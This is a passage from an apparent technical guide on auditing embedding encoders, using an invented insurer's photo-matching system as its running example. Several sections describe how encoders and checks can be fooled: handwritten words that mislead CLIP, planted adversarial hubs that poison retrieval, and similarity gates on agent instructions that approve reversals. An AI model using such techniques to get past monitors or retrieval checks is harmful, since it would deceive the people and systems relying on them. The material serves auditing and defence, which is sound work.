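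The tolerance is a more practical problem. The theorem guarantees only that different texts get different vectors, while a re-encoding check accepts any text whose vector falls within the tolerance. Repeated encodings of the same text, with a similarity of 0.9999994, are already about a thousand times further apart than the threshold of 0.000001. For a long written claim, the difficult case is a copy with one digit of the amount changed. The auditor should encode such a copy and see whether the check rejects it.

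### When a provider changes or retires the encoder

An auditor can repeat the encoding only while the same encoder is available. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested four commercial language models on investment decisions in September 2025 and tried to test them again a year later. By then, providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn another from the service Facchini had used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities was about four-fifths as large as before. Providers gave at most six months' notice of changes, and sometimes none. Customers who rent an encoder similarly depend on a model name. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model named in compliance documents may not be the one in use.

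Facchini recommends that every response include the version of the model that produced it, but the version alone may not be enough to reproduce a result. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept the weights of a small language model fixed and varied only the arithmetic. Strict 32-bit arithmetic on three graphics cards matched a more precise reference on all 204,204 decisions. A faster setting changed 41 decisions on one card and 39 on another, with only some in common. In one task, a low-precision configuration of a larger model, which also rounded the weights, selected 54 per cent of people instead of 45 per cent. If the insurer runs the encoder itself, it should therefore log the number format and hardware. It can also hash the weights before each run, as Zhang and Chu did.

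An insurer that rents its encoder can't hash the weights, but it can keep 100 reference photos and encode them every day. If the photos' vectors suddenly move outside their usual range, the service has changed, and the insurer knows the date to within a day.

Once the provider retires the encoder, an auditor can still recompute the score of 0.94 from the two stored vectors. But nobody can use the old encoder to encode the customer's photo again or to test an altered version. A new encoder's score for the same two photos does not show what the old one would have given. As a rough substitute, the auditor could use photos with reliable records to fit a rotation from the new encoder's vectors to the old ones, much as Zhao and Li did between CLIP models. If the rotated vector for the customer's photo is then far from the stored one, the insurer may have mixed up two files. This check would not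 distinguish near-copies. It would be better for the provider to deposit the weights and preprocessing code with a third party before retiring the encoder.

### Tamper-evident logs

After an encoder is retired, the insurer's log may be the only evidence that links a photo to its vector, so an auditor needs to know whether anyone has altered the log. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a software library in which each log entry includes a hash of the previous one. Changing an entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries in 2,000 trials, and the software detected every change, as expected from its design. Recording an entry took about 22 microseconds, far less than encoding a photo usually takes.

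The chain protects entries only after the software has recorded them. If the insurer logged the wrong photo hash, the log will preserve the error. An insurer that controls the whole log could also change an old entry and recompute every hash after it. To make such changes detectable, it would have to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside the company, such as a timestamping service. Nakrani leaves this feature to future work. If the insurer had sent out such a hash on the day of the flag, an auditor could detect whether it later changed the logged photo hash, encoder version or score in response to the customer's complaint.

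## What nearest neighbours show

Once an auditor knows which photo the insurer encoded, listing that photo's nearest neighbours is the most direct way to find out which other photos the encoder treats as similar.

The auditor chooses a reference collection, such as the 50,000 photos in the insurer's archive, and makes sure the same encoder version and preprocessing produced all the vectors. The auditor then ranks the stored photos by their cosine similarity to the customer's photo and looks at the top *k*, for example ten.

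The list shows which photos in this collection the encoder places closest to the customer's, but not why they are close. If all ten neighbours show silver cars with dented doors on wet roads, the similarity may come from the paint, the dent, the road or a compression pattern that nobody noticed. Separating these causes requires edited photos or methods that attribute the similarity score to parts of the two pictures. The nearest photos may also not be very similar to the customer's, since even a photo of a cat has ten nearest neighbours in an archive of cars.

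### How the collection changes the list

The list depends on what else is in the archive. In this invented example, the customer's vector is the same in every row.

| Archive | Three highest similarities | Flag at 0.92? |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 photos | 0.94 (the earlier claim), 0.91, 0.90 | Yes |
| The same, without the earlier claim | 0.91, 0.90, 0.89 | No |
| The first archive plus 5,000 photos from a dealer in silver cars | 0.96 (dealer), 0.95 (dealer), 0.94 (the earlier claim) | Yes |

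An auditor who repeats the search a year later should use only the photos that were in the archive on the day of the flag. Otherwise, deletions and new claims could change the result even though the encoder is the same.

A growing archive also produces more false matches at a fixed threshold. Suppose one in a million pairs of unrelated photos has a similarity above 0.92, and these matches occur independently. A new photo then has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one false match in an archive of 50,000, and a 63 per cent chance in an archive of a million.

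### An audit of 1.6 million scientific papers

One neighbour list is only anecdotal evidence, so a systematic audit compares the neighbours of many items with labels that do not come from the encoder. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (Yoo, 2026) did this for scientific papers, with labels derived from citations. Yoo used a pool of 200,000 papers in each of eight fields, encoded every title and abstract with four text encoders, and found each paper's 100 nearest neighbours in its pool.

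To get the labels, Yoo linked papers that cite one another, that share at least three references, or that at least three other papers cite together. A clustering algorithm divided the resulting network of 3.58 million papers into 73,477 sub-fields and split the larger ones into groups that Yoo calls research agendas. The table gives the share of neighbours in the same group as the query paper. The ranges are across the eight fields in the first row and across the four encoders in the other rows.

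| Neighbour | Same sub-field | Same research agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Random paper from the pool | 0.16–2.63% | 0.009–0.046% |
| Nearest neighbour | 61–68% | 36–44% |
| Top 10 | 45–52% | 15–21% |

Among the top 100 neighbours, the share with the same research agenda fell to between 5 and 9 per cent. All these rates are far above chance, so the encoders capture something about a paper's subject, but they often miss narrower distinctions. For one paper on ultraviolet observations of a type of young star, all ten neighbours were about the same type of star, but nine belonged to other research agendas, such as X-ray or infrared studies. Those results would suit a reader interested in that type of star better than one looking for papers on the same agenda.

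Yoo's conclusion that eight in ten retrieved papers are off-agenda may overstate the problem. The text describes the match rate for *k* = 10 as a share of the whole top ten, but the formula counts only the result at rank 10. If the calculations follow the formula, the match rate across the top ten must be higher, because closer neighbours match more often.

Many research agendas are also too small to fill the list. At the biomedical pool's chance level of 0.0088 per cent, a randomly chosen paper has on average about 17 others from its agenda in the pool, so even a perfect encoder could fill only about a sixth of the top 100 with matches. This may also explain much of the difference between fields, which Yoo attributes mainly to vocabulary. Ranking the eight fields by chance level, which reflects agenda size, gives the same order as ranking them by Gemini's match rates, except for engineering.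 Dividing the number of matches by the number possible would give a fairer score.

The comparison between encoders is more reliable because the pools were the same for all four. SPECTER2 had the lowest average at both levels even though it learned from pairs of papers linked by citations, so training on a relationship does not guarantee that neighbour lists reproduce it well.

The insurer could use claim numbers much as Yoo used citations. For each photo in a sample, it would check whether the nearest neighbour comes from the same claim. It would then compare how often this happens with how often a randomly chosen photo comes from the same claim, and with the number of matches available. This would show how well the encoder places photos of the same car near each other, but not how often it confuses two different cars.

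### Where two encoders disagree

Comparing two encoders is a quick way to find such confusions. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced a search for pairs of images with a similarity above 0.95 in a CLIP model but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions. The researchers used pairs from two large image collections to write 300 simple questions about visible differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7 per cent of the questions correctly. If the insurer used this CLIP model, its system would flag all of these pairs, since they score above 0.92.

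The researchers then tested whether newer and larger CLIP-type models could tell such images apart. They sorted the differences into nine kinds, with 15 pairs of images for each, and had each model match the two images in a pair with two descriptions. They counted a pair as correct only if the model matched both images correctly.

| Model | Parameters, millions | Pairs matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
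| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 428 | 19.3% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-H/14 | 986 | 25.2% |
| EVA02 ViT-bigE/14+ | 5,045 | 33.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-SO/14 | 877 | 37.8% |
| DFN ViT-H/14 | 986 | 39.3% |

The better models scored 66.7 per cent on colour, but no model exceeded 26.7 per cent on the direction an object faces or on text in the image. Each kind has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes a score by 6.7 points. All these models date from before February 2024, so we can't infer from their scores how well the encoders of 2026 would do. The test also uses descriptions, so some errors may come from the text encoder. The insurer would learn more by computing the similarity of the two images in each pair with its own encoder.

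Disagreement between encoders does not show which one is right for a given task. DINOv2 might give a low score to two photos of the same car from different angles, even though the insurer would want them to match. Scores from different encoders are on different scales, so 0.6 in DINOv2 may be high or low compared with its usual scores. Comparing neighbour lists avoids the problem of scale. If two encoders' top-ten lists for the customer's photo have three photos in common, that is far more than the 0.002 expected from random lists in an archive of 50,000. The other seven photos on each list are worth a closer look.

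### Hubs

Some items, called hubs, appear among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. The standard measure is the *k*-occurrence, the number of other items that have a given item in their top *k*. Its average is always *k*. Items with a *k*-occurrence of zero are antihubs, and a top-*k* search from any other item in the collection never returns them.

*GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) measured hubs in 17 combinations of encoder and dataset, using lists of five neighbours. The table shows its results for ImageNet photos.

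| Encoder | Appearances of the top 1% of images, relative to the average | Images that never appear |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 4.4 times | 10% |
| Inceptionv3 | 5.7 times | 20% |
| DINOv3 | 8.0 times | 20% |
| VGG16 | 12.6 times | 20% |

Without hubs, the first measure would be slightly above 2 and the second would be below 1 per cent. DINOv2 on ImageNet was the mildest of the 17 cases by the first measure. DINOv3, its successor, had more hubs on all four image datasets.

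Hubs arise when some regions are more crowded with vectors than others. In a round cloud of vectors with many dimensions, the squared distance between two points is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre. A point slightly nearer the centre is therefore slightly nearer to almost every other point. Deleting the hubs does not help, because the next most central points become hubs.

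Points spread evenly over a sphere have no such centre and produce no hubs, but real embedding vectors are not spread evenly. When Salvy and colleagues scaled the vectors to length 1, the first measure fell only from 8.8 to 6.0 on average, and the share of antihubs fell from 20 to 12 per cent. The insurer's normalised vectors can therefore still have hubs.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NeighborRetr*, found the same pattern when they used captions to search for images with CLIP. A few images appeared in the top 15 for very many captions, while many others hardly appeared. They distinguish good hubs, which are relevant to the queries that return them, from bad hubs, which are not. The images that appeared most often tended to be bad hubs. But they judged relevance partly by the similarity of captions in CLIP's own text encoder, so their labels depend partly on the model they tested.

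The customer's complaint may depend on whether the earlier photo is a hub. On average, a photo appears in ten of the other photos' top-ten lists. If the earlier photo appears in 900, its presence at the top of the customer's list is weak evidence that she reused it. Since the insurer's system uses a threshold of 0.92, the auditor should also count the unrelated photos whose similarity to the earlier one exceeds it.

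### Correcting for hubs

One family of corrections adjusts each distance for how crowded the surroundings of the two items are. The version called NICDM replaces the distance $d_{ij}$ between items *i* and *j* with

$$d'_{ij}=d_{ij}\,\frac{\bar\mu}{\sqrt{\mu_i\mu_j}},$$

where $\mu_i$ is item *i*'s average distance to its own nearest neighbours and $\bar\mu$ is the mean of these averages. For a single query, only $\mu_j$ affects the order. Suppose a hub lies at a distance of 0.40 from the customer's photo, which is a similarity of 0.92, and has an average neighbour distance of 0.20. Another photo lies at 0.45, a similarity of about 0.90, with an average of 0.50. Dividing each distance by the square root of the average gives 0.89 for the hub and 0.64 for the other photo, so the other photo moves ahead.

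Salvy and colleagues found that repeating this correction until all the averages were nearly equal almost eliminated hubs. The top 1 per cent of items then appeared 1.7 times as often as the average, and almost no item was missing from every list. After only one round, the top 1 per cent appeared 3.1 times as often as the average, and 3 per cent of items were missing from every list. The lists became more even, but these figures don't measure whether the new neighbours are more relevant. Salvy and colleagues cite better evidence of relevance from earlier work, in which similar corrections improved classification by nearest neighbours.

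Lin and colleagues instead change the encoder's training to bring relevant neighbours closer and make neglected items easier to find. They note that many corrections made after training need a set of typical queries and may work less well when real queries differ from that set. An auditor can use any of these methods to test whether hubs explain a match, but should report both the corrected list and the different one the deployed system used.

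Attackers can also plant hubs. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which one planted item was the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries. The paper's own detector counts how often each item appears in the results of varied queries. It found 90 per cent of planted hubs when it flagged only 0.2 per cent of the items.

### Close scores and missed neighbours

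Similarities between random vectors become harder to tell apart as the number of dimensions grows. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, shows that if the coordinates are independent and average zero, cosine similarities cluster around 0 with a typical spread of 1/√*m* in *m* dimensions, or about 0.044 in 512 dimensions. The gap between the best and second-best match also tends to shrink as dimensions are added, so a small disturbance can change which match ranks first.

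Lopez Fune's experiments use unrelated artificial vectors, but trained encoders place some inputs much closer together than chance would. A similarity of 0.92 is about 21 times the random spread. Concentration therefore does not make the insurer's neighbours meaningless, but the order of photos with nearly equal scores may still be unreliable.

According to *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026), the same items stay in the top *k* if every vector moves by at most ε and the next item is more than 4ε farther away than the *k*th. Repeated calls to an encoder can move a vector by about 0.001, so the condition requires a gap of more than about 0.004. If the tenth neighbour has a similarity of 0.900 and the eleventh 0.899, their distances differ by only 0.002, so the condition does not guarantee the same top ten. If the eleventh has a similarity of 0.895, the difference is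 0.011, which is enough to guarantee it.

This matters for audits that use neighbours to judge fairness. Such an audit might compare the decision on the customer's claim with the decisions on the ten most similar claims, scoring each comparison 1 for equal treatment and 0 otherwise. Replacing one neighbour can then change the average score by 0.1, even though no decision has changed. Maity therefore suggests disturbing the data repeatedly and reporting how much the audit's result varies.

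The search software can also miss true neighbours. To save time, many vector databases use approximate search, which compares the query with only part of the collection. One method groups the stored vectors into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest to the query, so it can miss a close match just across a cluster's border. The insurer's system could then fail to flag a photo even though an earlier photo scores above 0.92.

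Exact search compares the query with every stored vector. For a million photos, each stored as a vector of 512 numbers, that takes about half a billion multiplications per query, which an ordinary computer can do easily. The auditor can therefore run both exact and approximate search on a sample of queries and report the share of true neighbours that the approximate search found.

### Which sets of results are possible

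Even exact search with a well-trained encoder has a limit, because vectors of a given length cannot produce every possible set of results. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, derive a bound for a collection of *n* documents with vectors of *d* numbers. Suppose that for every set of *k* documents, some query returns exactly that set, and that the lowest-scoring document in the set beats every other document by at least 2γ. Then

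$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}.$$

The left side is the number of possible sets. Two queries that return different sets must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the query vectors cannot overlap. They all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, and comparing the volumes gives the maximum number of queries. With a gap of 0.2 and a million documents, each vector needs at least 12 numbers for every pair of documents to be returned by some query, 52 for every set of ten and 425 for every set of 100.

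Weller and colleagues also trained the vectors directly, without an encoder, to return every pair of documents in a collection. They increased the number of documents until training failed, then extrapolated to longer vectors. They estimated that training would fail at about 500,000 documents for vectors of 512 numbers and 250 million for vectors of 4,096. They then built a test of simple questions, such as who likes apples, whose correct answers cover many combinations of documents. They report that even the best encoders failed on it.

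In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) reply that short vectors can do much better than this suggests. They prove that a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log *n* is enough to achieve nearly the widest possible gap, and they prove a matching lower bound. For a fixed *k*, squaring the size of the collection therefore only doubles the required dimension.

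The two theorems are compatible, since Weller and colleagues give a number of dimensions below which success is impossible, and Bangachev and colleagues give one at which it is possible. For a fixed gap and small *k*, both numbers grow with the logarithm of the collection size. The two groups disagree about how to interpret the experiment. Weller and colleagues used InfoNCE, the type of contrastive loss that CLIP uses. When Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a loss that scores each query–document pair separately, training succeeded with close to the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The predicted failure at 500,000 documents therefore seems to come from the training method rather than the geometry.

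The reply also changes how to read the bound for large sets. If every document has its own axis, a query can give *k* documents a similarity of 1/√*k* each and all others 0. Bangachev and colleagues show that no arrangement gives a much wider gap when all sets of *k* must be possible. For sets of 100, the widest gap is therefore about 0.1, so no vector length can achieve the gap of 0.2 assumed in the figure of 425. With a gap of 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of 335.

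Neither result guarantees that a real encoder will perform well. The proof by Bangachev and colleagues allows any arrangement of vectors, while an encoder has to compute them from texts or images that were not in its training data. Their theorem also describes how the required length grows, but does not give a practical number for a particular system.

The limit found by Weller and colleagues is unlikely to explain why the four encoders score similarly, although Yoo suggests it does. The audit does not require an encoder to return every possible combination of papers. Each paper belongs to one agenda, so an ideal encoder could put all papers with the same agenda at one point and keep the points apart, which needs far fewer dimensions. The limit is more relevant to searches that combine conditions freely, such as "hail damage or a stolen mirror, but not both". The insurer's search for a single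 reused photo is among the easiest cases.

### A protocol for neighbour audits

An auditor could examine the insurer's encoder as follows.

1. Save the vectors and identifiers of all photos in the archive on the date in question. Draw 200 query photos at random and add the customer's. Repeat the search on random halves of the archive to see how much the lists depend on its contents.
2. Use exact search for the main results. Run the deployed search on the same queries and record which neighbours it misses.
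3. Report results for several values of *k*, such as 1, 10 and 100. In Yoo's audit, the share of neighbours with the same agenda fell from around 40 per cent to less than 10 over this range. Record the gap between the *k*th neighbour and the next one as well.
4. Compute the *k*-occurrence of every photo in the archive. Mark hubs in the lists, and count how many photos never appear.
5. Add comparison photos. Random ones from the archive show what chance would produce, but they are easy to tell from neighbours. A harder comparison uses photos with the same obvious properties, such as silver cars in daylight, that rank far down the list.
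6. Mix the neighbours and comparison photos in random order, and show each one to at least two people next to its query photo. They should not know the score, the rank or which group the photo comes from. Ask specific questions, such as whether both pictures show the same car or the same kind of damage, and report how often the raters agree.

If neighbours get much higher ratings than random photos but about the same as the matched silver cars, the encoder is probably grouping photos by colour and lighting. If the neighbours also show the same car more often than the matched photos do, the encoder captures something more specific, although we can't tell from the ratings alone which details it uses.

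## Testing the scores and decisions that depend on the vector

Neighbour lists can suggest that an encoder groups photos by colour or background, but they can't confirm it. To test this, an auditor can change only the colour or only the background of a photo, encode the edited version, and see how the similarity score and the decision change. The auditor only needs to be allowed to submit inputs.

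### Controlled edits

Suppose the auditor paints everything behind the customer's car grey. The similarity to the earlier photo falls from 0.94 to 0.90, below the threshold of 0.92, and the flag disappears. Repeated encodings differ by only about 0.001, so noise does not explain the drop. The table lists more edits, all with invented results.

| Edit | Score | Flag at 0.92? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | Yes |
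| Grey background in the customer's photo | 0.90 | No |
| Grey paint over an equal area of the car | 0.86 | No |
| The customer's car on 20 other backgrounds | 0.88–0.93 | In 4 of 20 |
| The same grey background in both photos | 0.95 | Yes |
| Photo darkened by a fifth | 0.94 | Yes |
| 5 per cent cropped from each side | 0.93 | Yes |

The grey paint removed the flag, but it both covered the road and added a flat grey area of a kind that the encoder may rarely have seen in training. The 20 replacement backgrounds separate these effects. The flag disappears with 16 of them, so the original background contributed to it. The car also contributed, because painting over part of it lowers the score even more. The auditor therefore shouldn't report the background as the flag's only cause.

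Painting both backgrounds grey raises the score, because the two photos now share a large grey area. An auditor who ran only this test would wrongly conclude that the background doesn't matter.

The edits do not show which part of the background matters, such as the wet road or a building. The decision changed partly because the original score was close to the threshold. If that score had been 0.97, the same drop of 0.04 would have left the flag in place, so the auditor should report both the change in score and the change in decision. To find out whether backgrounds affect the insurer's flags in general, the auditor would have to repeat the edits on a random sample of flagged pairs.

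### Negation and wording in text encoders

Some software for AI agents uses cosine similarity to check that a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a deployed check that flags a rewrite when its similarity to the original falls below 0.60. The check missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning, because the lowest similarity among them was 0.83. One edit turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug", and the two instructions had a similarity of 0.96.

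Raising the threshold would not have helped much, because 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99. Even thresholds tuned on the test data reached a balanced accuracy of at most 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two kinds of edit.

People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they change most of the words when they paraphrase it. Comparing typical reversals with typical paraphrases therefore mixes a change in meaning with a change in wording, and does not prove that encoders ignore negation. To separate the two changes, Frias wrote four variants of each instruction, combining the same or opposite meaning with close or distant wording.

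When reversals and paraphrases changed the wording equally, the two best of nine encoder configurations distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. When Frias compared close reversals with distant paraphrases, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests, meaning that every reversal in those tests scored higher than every paraphrase.

A fixed threshold can't use the information that the better encoders capture, because the best threshold depends on how much the wording has changed. Across five thresholds from existing software, nine configurations and two tasks, the median balanced accuracy was 0.525 and the highest was 0.700. The test had only ten pairs for each combination of meaning and wording, all labelled by one person. The results are good evidence that this check fails, but not a reliable estimate of how often similar checks fail elsewhere.

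*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) also reports that a clear difference between vectors can have little effect on their similarity score. In encoders that match images with text, adding "not" to a concept moved the text vector by 31 per cent of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. But for vectors of length 1, a move of 0.31 gives a cosine similarity of 0.95, so a system with a threshold of 0.92 would count "X" and "not X" as a match.

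Encoders can also fail to capture which word a negation applies to. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested this on the text side of two models that match captions with sounds. Moving the negation would, for example, turn "rain without thunder" into "thunder without rain". In WAVE-7B, such pairs had a similarity of 0.90, about the same as the 0.91 for a text that only names the sounds. In CLAP, the similarity was 0.70 after moving the negation, compared with 0.58 after replacing a sound with a different one.

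For search, the NevIR benchmark pairs two documents that are identical except for one negation with two queries, each answered by a different document. According to *Reproducing NevIR* (2025), an encoder passes only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, which random ranking achieves 25 per cent of the time. This rule catches encoders that ignore negation, because they rank the same document first both times and so would get half of the individual queries right but fail every pair.

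*NSFL* (2026) raised the share of pairs with both answers right on this benchmark by 19 to 25 percentage points without retraining the encoders. It doubles a document's score for the negated query and subtracts its score for the query without the negation, which amplifies the difference between them. A search system that uses this method must first recognise the negation and remove it from the query.

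Before running such tests, the auditor has to decide which edits *should* change the result. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses a test that treats a statement and a hedged version of it as fully similar. Frias counts weakening "must" to "should" as a change of meaning, and the deployed check did worst on edits of this type. Either choice can be right, depending on whether the system compares news reports or safety instructions.

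### Written words and backgrounds in photos

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) took 1,162 photos of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock with the word "taxi". They made two more versions of each photo, one with the word covered in the colour of the note and one with the same word typed in place of the handwriting. The note stays in the picture, so any difference in the results comes from the word. This avoids the problem with the grey paint in the insurer's case.

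Each encoder matched the photo to either the object's name or the handwritten word by comparing the photo's vector with the vectors of both texts. Across 99 encoders, the handwritten word reduced accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of them.

| Encoder (training data) | Word covered | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (WebLI) | 99 | 81 | 75 |
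| CLIP ViT-B/32 (LAION-2B) | 98 | 75 | 56 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (CommonPool XL) | 99 | 75 | 69 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 99 | 40 | 27 |
| CLIP RN50 (OpenAI) | 98 | 37 | 22 |

OpenAI's two encoders scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they chose the written word more often than the object. The two ViT-L/14 encoders have nearly the same accuracy when the word is covered but differ by 35 points when it is visible. So an auditor can't tell from an encoder's architecture or its accuracy on ordinary photos whether it has this weakness.

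Someone with access to the weights can make the model less vulnerable to misleading text in pictures. *Dyslexify* (2025) switches off the attention heads that pass on written text, which improved accuracy by up to 22 per cent on pictures with misleading words and reduced it by less than 1 per cent on ordinary ones. Small test sets make such defences harder to compare. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) uses three older sets, two of which have only 171 and 110 images. With 110 images, the margin of error can reach 9 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the 1,162 photos in *SCAM*.

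Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found a smaller effect from logos in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. They trained a classifier on CLIP's vectors to distinguish eight types of truck. Inserting the same logo into every test photo lowered the classifier's accuracy from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent.

They also tested whether people in a photo affect how fish are classified. When they kept only photos with people and rebalanced the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2 to 78.6 per cent for SimCLR and from 83.1 to 75.6 per cent for BarlowTwins, two encoders trained without captions. This is weaker evidence than an edit would give, because photos of people holding fish may also be harder to classify for other reasons.

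None of these experiments measures how much a shared word raises the similarity of two photos. The insurer could test this by adding the same garage watermark to 200 pairs of unrelated photos and counting how many pairs rise above 0.92.

### Attributing a score to pairs of parts

An auditor who does not know what to edit can use attribution, which divides a similarity score among parts of the inputs. The natural unit is a pair of parts, one from each input. Opitz and colleagues explain that the score comes from multiplying two vectors, so the effect of a patch in one photo depends on what the other photo contains.

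If an encoder just added up a contribution from each patch, the dot product of two photos' vectors would split exactly into one term for each pair of patches, one from each photo. Two photos of 49 patches each would give 2,401 terms. Real encoders mix the patches in more complicated ways, so attribution methods need a more elaborate calculation.

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, introduced integrated Jacobians. The method starts from an uninformative reference input, such as a row of padding tokens, and moves towards the real input in small steps. At each step, it measures how strongly each output coordinate responds to each input number. The average of these responses is a matrix *J*. For inputs *a* and *b* with references $r_a$ and $r_b$, the contribution of the pair (*i*, *j*) is

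$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\,(J_a^\top J_b)_{ij}\,(b-r_b)_j,\qquad \sum_{i,j}A_{ij}=e(a)^\top e(b).$$

Here *e*(*a*) is the embedding vector of *a*. Adding the contributions for each pair of tokens gives a table of token pairs. The second equation means that all contributions add up to the score, so the auditor can measure the error from using a limited number of steps.

The equation holds exactly only if the reference has a vector of zeros and the score is a plain dot product. Möller and colleagues therefore shifted the vectors, dropped the normalisation and fine-tuned the encoder again, which lowered the best encoder's result on a similarity benchmark from 87.6 to 85.9. The bigger problem for an audit is that the explanation applies to the modified encoder, not the one that made the decision. An approximate version works on unmodified encoders, and *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict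 Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses it on CLIP to score each pairing of a word with an image patch.

Showing only the strongest token pairs is also risky, because large positive and negative contributions often cancel out. In the experiments of Möller and colleagues, the top 5 per cent of pairs added up to 77 per cent of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points.

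BiLRP instead takes one output coordinate and traces its value back through the network, dividing it at each layer in proportion to what each unit contributed. It does this for both inputs, multiplies the two resulting maps, and adds up the products over all coordinates. Both methods need the encoder's weights. Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, object that such methods take a great deal of computation and explain the score but not what the vector contains.

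In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) use a method that needs no gradients. They hide random parts of an image and its caption, record the similarity each time, and fit a formula that gives a value to every part and every pair of parts. Because the encoder processes images and captions separately, 1,000 masked versions of each give a million scores from 2,000 encodings. For one picture, the strongest pair was the word "doll" in the caption and a patch with the printed word "dollar". The method should also work for two photos, so the insurer's auditor could try it without the supplier's weights.

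### Does the attribution match the encoder?

Researchers can test an attribution method on an encoder for which they know the correct attributions. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020), which introduced BiLRP, trained a network to copy a hand-written similarity rule. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, trained a text encoder to count the nouns that two sentences share, so only pairs of identical nouns should matter. BiLRP's attributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to the correct ones, compared with 0.62 for a simpler gradient method and 0.67 for comparing the token vectors directly.

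For an ordinary encoder, nobody knows the correct ranking of the input's parts by importance, so researchers test a proposed ranking by deleting or inserting parts in that order. If the ranking is accurate, deleting the top few parts should lower the score sharply. Vasileiou and Eberle instead added the most relevant tokens first, and found that BiLRP's order brought the vector close to the full sentence's vector fastest.

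A popular alternative checks whether the method highlights the object that the caption names. But if the encoder relies on the background, an accurate explanation will highlight the background and fail this test. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) warns that such tests do not measure faithfulness. For example, Baniecki and colleagues found that on images made of four objects, a method called XCLIP matched words to objects best, with a score of 0.92, yet ranked the parts poorly in the deletion test.

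Attribution is most useful for deciding what to test next. Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a medical image encoder, and found that it represented pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar largely because both images had text printed on them. They did not need to suspect the text beforehand. An auditor who finds something like this can remove the text from the images and measure how the scores change.

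### Association tests for social bias

An association test measures whether an encoder places one social group closer to certain ideas than it places another. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the best-known version, the Word Embedding Association Test, in 2017. It scores each name in two groups by its average similarity to one set of words, such as "honest" and "reliable", minus its average similarity to an opposing set, such as "dishonest" and "fraud". The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores across all the names.

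Suppose the averages are 0.03 for one group of names and 0.01 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The effect size is then 1.0, half the maximum of 2. The underlying difference in similarity is only 0.02, and whether it affects anyone depends on how a system uses the vectors. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2021), Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation between association measures and unequal errors across hundreds of trained models.

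A controlled edit measures the possible harm more directly than the effect size does. If the insurer also compares written claims with past cases of fraud, the auditor can take 1,000 real claims, swap only the names, and count how many decisions change. That number can be low even if the effect size is large, and it can be high when the effect size is zero, for example if the names used to calculate the effect size were too few or too old-fashioned to represent the customers. Swapping names will still miss differences that come from dialect, address or the type of car.

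### What benchmark averages leave out

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) tests text encoders on many public datasets for tasks such as search, classification and clustering. Its average score is a reasonable basis for a shortlist, because it compares encoders on the same data. But an encoder with a good average can still do poorly on the one task a buyer cares about.

An encoder's benchmark scores can also rise without the encoder improving in general. In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) attribute this to test items leaking into the training data and to training that concentrates on the benchmark's domains. To test how far results depend on exact wording, they had a language model paraphrase the benchmark's texts and ran five encoders on the new versions. In the similarity tasks, which compare an encoder's scores with human ratings, the average result over six runs fell by 3.9 points.

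| Encoder | Original texts | Paraphrased texts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | 84.9 | 79.9 |
| mxbai-embed-large | 84.4 | 79.3 |
| E5 Mistral 7B | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| all-mpnet-base | 80.4 | 75.4 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 69.3 | 67.6 |

The ranking stayed the same, but the gap between the second and third encoders shrank from 3.0 points to 0.6. Some of the decline may come from imperfect paraphrases, which other language models rated 4.2 to 4.7 out of 5 for similarity to the originals.

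The similarity tasks also don't test whether a threshold works, because they measure Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. If an encoder squeezed all its similarities into the range from 0.93 to 0.99 without changing their order, its correlation would stay the same, but the insurer's system would flag every photo.

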